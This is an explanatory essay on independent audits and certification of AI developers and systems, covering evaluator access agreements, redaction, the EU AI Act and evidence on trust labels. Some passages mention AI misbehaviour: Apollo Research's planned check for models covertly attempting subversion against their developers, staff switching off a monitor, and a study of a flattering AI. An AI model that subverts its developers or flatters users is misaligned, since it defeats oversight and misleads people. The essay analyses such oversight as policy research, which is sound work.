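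| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of a model from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | OpenAI can redact confidential information | METR publishes independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected safety tests and many past transcripts | OpenAI can request the removal of any non-public information | Transluce controls the text but cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
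| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Goodfire publishes some findings, but mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Of the evaluators, METR has the broadest access at Anthropic. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. To him, Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over US$5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

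SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's work, but they have less access and narrower rights to publish than METR does. A reader told only that Anthropic has independent evaluators would not know about these differences.

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI limits what it can publish from employees' statements, which could matter a great deal. Suppose an engineer tells the team that staff often switch off a monitor to save time. Apollo Research can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. The rule may keep misunderstandings and gossip out of a public report, but it also lets OpenAI hold back testimony about the things that records are least likely to show. Apollo Research can at least report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

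The ban on publishing results about internal-only models removes more from Transluce's public report. OpenAI will let Transluce examine at least one such model, but the results will appear only in the complete version, which will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Outsiders know least about internal-only models, and Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks arise before release.

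Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but a developer could also use them to keep out a critic. Transluce has promised to publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, and it would help if evaluators also published which of their staff a developer refused.

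### What redaction took out

An outside evaluator may be free to share its conclusions but unable to publish much of the evidence for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It let METR share its main conclusions about risk freely, but cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

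METR was allowed to disclose the cuts, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is far better than leaving the gaps unexplained. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Readers lose most from redaction in a case like this, because they could reasonably rely on METR to report the direction of clear evidence, but they need to see evidence that experts could interpret differently.

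The assessment did reveal one misleading statement. In August, Anthropic publicly described the speed-up of its research as significant but below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that the company might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement was true, but readers could easily have taken it to mean that the factor was well below two.

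Also on 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A developer has an incentive to interpret its own threshold generously, so a second opinion is most useful on this question. The review came almost four months after 15 July, when Anthropic had already released newer models.

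### Testing the reasons for secrecy

Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Its answer is to show the information to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions with whatever evidence Anthropic can release.

Security is a serious reason, because every outside organisation is another place from which information can leak. METR (2026) reported two incidents. In March attackers stole an access key for public models and ran up a large bill, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. METR's confidentiality policy has six levels. At the strictest, only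 the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

Developers can further reduce the risk of leaks by having evaluators work on site, as OpenAI does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic likewise supplied company equipment and workspace. If sensitive data never leaves the developer's machines, fear of a leak is a weak reason to hide it from evaluators. Developers still have good reason not to publish details such as a working method for getting past a filter on weapons questions.

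Cuts made to protect trade secrets are harder to judge. Anthropic described its cuts to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Speeding up rivals would hurt Anthropic's business, but it might also harm safety if those rivals responded by racing harder. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a cut hides a real secret or an embarrassing fact, and the company benefits from claiming secrecy. A neutral reader could settle this by examining each cut before publication. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce partly provides for this, because Transluce can take a dispute over redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee is meant to be independent of management, but it still belongs to OpenAI's parent foundation, and a court or regulator would be more convincing.

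Letting evaluators read customers' conversations also raises privacy concerns. An audit like New York's avoids most of them because counts of applicants by group reveal little about any one person. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a model deceived somebody has to read what the model wrote. The developer can remove names and let evaluators read the text on site, though people often identify themselves in passing. Privacy is a poor reason to withhold records of how a developer's own agents behaved in a test, because no customer took part.

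### What a standard would have to settle

Evaluators disagree about what an audit of an AI developer should check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them, then report publicly. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, doubts that this is possible yet. She argues that companies' claims are too vague to verify and that researchers have no settled way of measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She would rather have evaluators investigate open questions, as scientists do, and publish as much of the evidence as they can.

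Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI will test four claims, which give some support to each side. One is that models have not attempted subversion (covertly working against their developers) during internal use. A single clear attempt in the logs would disprove this, so it is worth checking even if no search could prove it. Another is that "strong evaluations" do not lead models to attempt subversion. Evaluators could argue endlessly about whether an evaluation was strong, which is Cotra's point. Claims like the first suit an audit, but those like the second need more research before anyone can write a standard for them.

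Cotra also argues that published evidence lets outsiders evaluate the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a careful investigation from a friendly one. She admits that METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in fell short of her ideal, because it described the methods but left out the code and the instructions given to the AI tools. With the evidence published, she says, readers would still have to trust the evaluator not to lie, but they wouldn't have to trust that it made every difficult judgement correctly.

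Financial auditors check accounts against criteria set in advance, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes auditing software the same way. It develops criteria for New York's hiring law. The framework's developers, who also perform audits under that law, warn that a purely mathematical test cannot capture all the effects of bias. Set criteria make audits comparable and leave less room for leniency, but they can also lead auditors to focus on whatever is easy to measure. This is a bigger danger for AI models because their abilities change within months.

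A standard can cover the conditions of an audit even without agreement on the audit's content. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators, and Transluce will use it to document the terms it worked under. If every evaluator did this, readers could easily see who chose the team, who paid and what the developer cut.

All of this is voluntary. Cotra expects that reducing the risk of losing control of AI will eventually require shared technical standards, enforced on every company and across borders. New York's experience suggests that a law requiring audits should define precisely which companies and models it covers, so that companies cannot decide this for themselves. It should also make companies register any exemption they claim, so that staying silent is grounds for suspicion. The regulator would need to check a sample itself, as the Comptroller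 did, and the law would need to state what a developer must do after a bad result.

### Access agreed before a crisis

In 2017, Kenya's electoral commission offered the Supreme Court's experts a look at its servers 70 minutes before their report was due. An AI developer that negotiates access only after a disaster will be under similar pressure. Its lawyers will advise it to reveal little, and the evidence may already have changed. On 28 July 2026, the same month as the Hugging Face break-in, METR published an outline of the questions, access and publication rights that an investigation of misbehaving AI agents would need. The outline would have been more useful if it had been available before the break-in.

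The new agreements are an improvement in this respect. Transluce published its terms on 13 November, about three weeks before its staff were due to start. It can ask for more access during the work. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will report each refusal and how it affected the conclusions. Readers of the report can then treat a refusal as evidence against OpenAI, as Kenya's judges could when the commission refused to open its systems, although no judge will do so here.

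The weakness of voluntary access is that the developer can end it. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and Transluce and OpenAI have not yet finalised the larger assessment they intend for early 2027. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has there, whereas bank supervisors, to whom Amodei compared METR, act for the state. An agreement would be stronger if it required the developer to keep access open and preserve its records for a fixed period after any serious incident, when the developer will most want to end access.

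### Who could contest an assurance

A losing candidate has a strong motive to find fault with an election and the legal right to challenge it, by a set deadline, in a court that can annul the result. Nobody is in that position when an AI developer declares a model safe.

Rejected job applicants in New York come fairly close. They have a motive and can complain to the city, but many never learn that software screened them. For catastrophic risks there isn't even a group like this, because the possible victims include almost everyone and no one person has a special claim. Once the harm has happened, it is also too late to contest the assurance.

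Rival developers have the skill to challenge a safety claim and would often want to. Like opposition parties, they might find real faults that a friendly reviewer missed. They might also object only to delay a competitor or learn its methods. All developers also share an interest in lenient rules. Rivals' challenges would be most useful where they could repeat a published test without seeing any secrets.

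Employees usually know about problems first. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns states that employees may report to government agencies, and names four, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California Attorney General's office. None of them exists mainly to judge whether an AI model is safe, so an engineer's technical objection may reach an official who cannot assess it.

Embedded evaluators have both skill and access, and METR's disagreement over Anthropic's threshold shows that they will contest a developer's judgement in public. But they cannot force the developer to answer, and they need its goodwill to be invited back.

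A public regulator could serve as the missing court. It would hear objections from evaluators, employees and researchers with evidence, order access, and decide whether the developer could release the model or had to restrict it. The law would have to set a workable deadline for that decision. Kenya's judges found 14 days too short for an election case, while a wait of many months could leave a developer far behind foreign rivals outside the regulator's jurisdiction. Models that a company uses only internally have no release date, so the deadline would have to run from another event, such as the first internal use. The regulator should also accept new objections when new evidence appears, since a model stays in use long after the decision to release it.

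A regulator would need staff who could understand what they were shown. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Developers constantly replace and adjust their models, so a test soon cannot be repeated unless somebody keeps the version the evaluators examined. If developers were required to preserve that version, with its filters and the test materials, a second team could check the first team's result, much as the Comptroller's staff went back to the same 32 companies.

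## Certification of AI systems

A regulator could not examine every AI product itself. For many other goods, from lifts to pacemakers, European law leaves much of the checking to manufacturers and to private companies that manufacturers pay for certification. The European Union (EU) is extending this arrangement to AI, and some AI companies also buy certificates that no law requires.

Certification starts with a standard, which sets out what a product or an organisation has to do. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, examines certification companies and approves the competent ones. A business that wants a certificate hires and pays one of these companies. For the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, auditors first read the business's documents and then visit to see whether staff follow them. The business has to fix any serious failings they find before it gets the certificate.

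The certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors return about once a year for a shorter surveillance audit, and the certification company can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the business no longer meets the standard. Between visits, there may be no outside checks. *Trust in data processing*, a guide for small firms from the German research institute WIK, points out that a seal confirms that the business met the criteria on a specific date.

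### A certified company can sell a poor product

ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a pass mark for any use of AI. Suppose two companies sell chatbots that give advice on debt. Both have procedures that require staff to assess risks, test every new model against a pass mark and record complaints. One company sets its pass mark at 90% correct answers, and its chatbot scores 92%. The other sets it at 99.5%, and its chatbot scores 99.9%. Over 100,000 questions, the first chatbot gives 8,000 wrong answers and the second gives 100. Both companies followed their procedures, so an auditor could properly certify both.

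The security blog SimeonOnSecurity compares it with ISO/IEC 27001, a similar standard for information security, and notes that certified organisations still suffer break-ins. The certificate still has some value. A company that records complaints and makes someone responsible for them will probably find more of its mistakes, and a regulator can later inspect its records. The chatbot's customers would learn more from a product certificate, because an assessor would ask the chatbot debt questions and compare its score with a pass mark in the standard. Even then, the result would apply only to the version tested and to questions like those in the test.

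### Breast implants and tractors

The case of the French silicone breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows how badly certification can fail when nobody tests the product. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system. PIP's paperwork described medical-grade gel, but the company filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. It never tested an implant or checked the business records, which could have revealed what silicone PIP was buying. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then some 300,000 women around the world had the implants.

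In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the law on medical devices did not generally require certifiers to make surprise visits or test products, although they had to act on signs of trouble. The same year, the EU adopted a new law that requires certifiers to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product. The stricter law also caused delays because there were too few approved certifiers to reassess existing devices in time, and in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines by several years.

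Certification has worked much better where the test closely resembles the danger. Tractors used to overturn and crush their drivers, so from 1959 Sweden required new tractors to have a protective frame of an approved type. Engineers tested each type by swinging a heavy weight into it. According to the safety researcher Bengt Springfeldt, deaths from overturning fell from 17 a year per 100,000 tractors in the late 1950s to 0.3 in 1990. Much of this decline was due to the law that made the frames compulsory, since certifying optional frames would have protected only the farmers who bought them. But the test ensured that the frames were strong enough, and they did not change after leaving the factory. AI products change often, and testers can seldom reproduce the danger so directly.

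### Who assesses AI under European law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies this kind of product law to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Before the sale, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements such as those for data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Where the Act requires an outside assessor, the provider hires a notified body, a certification company that a national authority has approved.

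The table draws on the European Commission's official web page for the article on conformity assessment, *Article 43*, and on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the same article, *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*. It also draws on *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as sorting CVs, marking exams or assessing loan applications | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
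| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems without such standards | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |

For the products in the last row, some laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessor by following harmonised standards. If the product contains AI, the manufacturer has this option only if it also applies standards or official specifications that cover all the AI requirements. The July amendment moved machinery out of this group, and the European Commission must write separate AI rules for it.

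Most of the listed uses therefore need no outside assessor. In the self-assessment procedure reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider checks its own quality system and then compares its technical documents with the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines both the quality system and the documents, and continues to monitor the quality system. It can also run its own tests if the provider's are not good enough. Providers can generally choose their notified body, which creates the same risk of leniency as when developers choose their auditors. For systems that police or immigration authorities will use, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

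A provider can also decide that a system on the list is not high-risk, because it poses no significant risk of harm. Employers have similar discretion under New York's law on hiring software, but the EU requires the provider to document its reasons and register the system in a database, so there is at least a record of the claim. The July amendment simplified the registration but still requires it.

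### Why the EU postponed its rules

The Act's requirements are broad. For example, it demands an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. European standards organisations are writing harmonised standards to turn such phrases into specific steps. Once the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A provider can use another method but must then show that it satisfies the law.

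The standards were late. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 (Euronews, 2025), and the EU adopted it on 8 July 2026, less than four weeks before the first deadline. The EU's two main reasons were the missing standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies needed the standards before the requirements took effect. The delay is reasonable, since companies would otherwise have had to guess what the law meant, but it leaves job applicants waiting another 16 months for protection from badly made software.

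These assessments will not show whether a general-purpose model such as Claude or Gemini could contribute to a catastrophe. The Act sets separate duties for the developers of such models. They can rely on a code of practice, but following it does not give them a presumption of conformity.

### Who buys a seal

When certification is voluntary, its value depends partly on who applies. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared websites certified by TRUSTe, an organisation that sold privacy seals, with about half a million other popular sites. It used results from SiteAdvisor, whose software looked for spam, harmful downloads and similar problems. By this measure, 50 of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one.

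Economists call it adverse selection when an offer attracts the wrong people because they have the most to gain from it. In a hypothetical market of 1,000 online shops, 900 are honest and 100 are not. Most honest shops have regular customers and don't need a certification seal, so only 10% of them buy one. Dishonest shops depend on strangers, so 40% of them buy one. If the certifier accepts everyone, 130 shops have the seal and 40 of them, or 31%, are dishonest. Only 60 of the 870 shops without the seal, or 7%, are dishonest, so a customer would do better to choose one of those.

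Checking applicants can reverse this. A seal is good news about a shop only if honest shops are more likely to have one than dishonest shops are:

P(seal | honest) > P(seal | dishonest)

In the example, the left side is 10% and the right side is 40% before any checks, so the certifier has to turn away more than three-quarters of the dishonest applicants for the seal to mean anything. If it turns away 90% of them and no honest ones, four of the 94 shops with the seal are dishonest.

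TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of the study that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that all the others had to make changes before being certified. Even if the certifier in the example rejected 12% of its applicants, all of them dishonest, about 21% of the shops with a seal would still be dishonest. Edelman reports that TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything.

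The study has weaknesses. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. SiteAdvisor also tested for things that TRUSTe's rules did not cover, so a site could obey the rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman answers that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. That is a fair answer if the complaint is that the seal misled people, but a weaker one if the complaint is that TRUSTe did not enforce its own rules.

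A rival seal, BBBOnLine, checked applicants more carefully, and only three of its 287 sites failed. With so few failures, their advantage over uncertified sites was not statistically significant. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the estimate favoured uncertified sites. BBBOnLine's checks also caused a backlog, and the scheme later closed to new applicants.

An AI company with a well-known, reliable product may likewise gain less from a voluntary certificate than an unknown company with a poor product. Compulsory certification solves this problem because every company has to apply, but it doesn't make the assessment stricter.

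### Do people notice certificates?

A worthless seal does less harm if people ignore it, but experiments have produced conflicting evidence on whether people ignore AI labels. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people in Switzerland and found that a label could increase trust. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found no general effect, although trust rose among people who already trusted the institution behind the seal. One possible explanation, described in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), is that labels help most when people already consider a system moderately trustworthy.

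*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 520 people in Germany imagined investing an inheritance of €100,000. Each had one of four advisers: an AI with no quality assurance; an AI with a certificate from TÜV, which Germans know from car inspections; an AI with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly; or a human. On a five-point scale, average trust in the AI was 3.16 with no assurance, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. The type of assurance accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in trust and 0.3% of the variation in the amount invested, and neither effect was statistically significant.

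Assurance did raise participants' ratings of how well they understood the adviser, from 2.95 with no assurance to 3.30 with the proof. Few could have followed such a proof, so some of this confidence was probably misplaced. The certificate may have had little effect on trust because its description warned participants that certification did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly, a warning that real advertisements rarely include.

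Participants then learned whether their imaginary investment had made or lost money, which affected their trust far more than the assurance had. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of another experiment, describes a similar pattern among 644 people who used an AI system to identify bacterial infestation. Before use, average trust was 3.53 for a certified system and 3.19 for an uncertified one. Afterwards, trust depended mainly on how reliable the system had been, and a certified system that performed badly fell further short of people's expectations than an uncertified one that did.

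When an AI system's mistakes soon become obvious, people can learn to tell good systems from bad ones. But a rejected job applicant seldom finds out whether the software was unfair, and nobody should have to learn from experience that a chatbot helps people make weapons. Certificates matter most for faults like these, which users cannot discover for themselves.

Labels with several levels give buyers more information. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with traffic-light labels. People trusted and valued a product more when its label showed a higher level. They rated products without a label about the same as those with a middling one, so a company with a poor product would do better to show no label. Participants could read the labels, but because the products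 did not exist, the experiment could not test whether people would notice that a label was wrong.

The trust people report may also differ from how they behave. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested 2,610 people with an AI system that tended to flatter its users. Labels disclosing the flattery reduced trust slightly, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations, and made little difference to how much the system's advice swayed people. Wording can matter too. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for AI in cars that used one of the two words. "Trustworthy" did not change how they judged particular scenarios, but it made them more likely to see the AI as benevolent, although no certifier had tested it for benevolence.

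### When the model or the promise changes

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate remains valid when a company replaces its model, because it covers the company's procedures. The AI Act is stricter and requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, unless the provider planned the change and documented it in the original assessment. But the provider is the first to judge whether a change is substantial, and it would have to pay for the new assessment. A notified body's certificate for a biometric system can last four years, while developers often replace their models within months.

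Systems already on sale get more generous treatment. A provider that starts selling a high-risk system before the new dates can keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption spares companies from redesigning every existing product at once, but it also gives them a reason to launch early and then avoid major changes, including ones that would make the system safer.

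A certificate could instead include a fallback rule for updates. It would name the exact version the assessor tested. The developer would have to repeat the most important tests after each update, and the certificate would lapse if the system failed them or the developer did not run them within a set time. If it lapsed, customers would need to know whether to stop using the system or return to the previous version. A public register could show which certificates were still valid, so nobody would have to ask a court for them, as Raila Odinga did for the penetration-test certificates of Kenya's electoral commission.

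Developers can also change the promises that outsiders measure them against. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause AI development unilaterally. There is a case for this, since a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals carry on. But an auditor who checks whether a company follows its own policy will find it just as compliant after weakening that policy. The company might also keep a management certificate, provided it had followed its procedure for changing policies. Nigeria's electoral commission had similar freedom in 2023, because the duty to upload results was in guidelines that it wrote itself.

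A certifier could limit this freedom by listing the commitments it relied on and suspending the certificate if the company weakened any of them. The company could still change its mind, but customers would learn that the assurance no longer applied. A law or a contract with a fixed notice period would bind the company more firmly. But it would also make commitments that turned out to be useless harder to replace, so it should allow changes that an independent assessor judged at least as safe.

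### No agreed pass mark

Rival candidates in an election may dispute whether officials counted correctly, but they agree on what a correct count is. If the results forms and the official tally differ, one of them is wrong. But if an assessor finds that a chatbot gives dangerous help in one of every 10,000 attempts to obtain it, the assessor cannot pass or fail the chatbot until someone decides what rate is acceptable, which attempts to count and how much help is dangerous. Specialists still disagree about all three.

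Waiting for agreement before writing a standard would leave the public with little more than certificates for procedures. Writing one too early could be worse, because developers would train their models to pass its tests, and regulators might keep accepting those tests after they had stopped measuring the danger. Standards bodies could start with narrow uses where people can recognise a wrong answer, such as debt advice, and review the pass mark every few months. For catastrophic risks, an assessor could publish the test results and the reasons for accepting them without issuing a certificate, because a simple pass would hide how much the decision depended on judgement.
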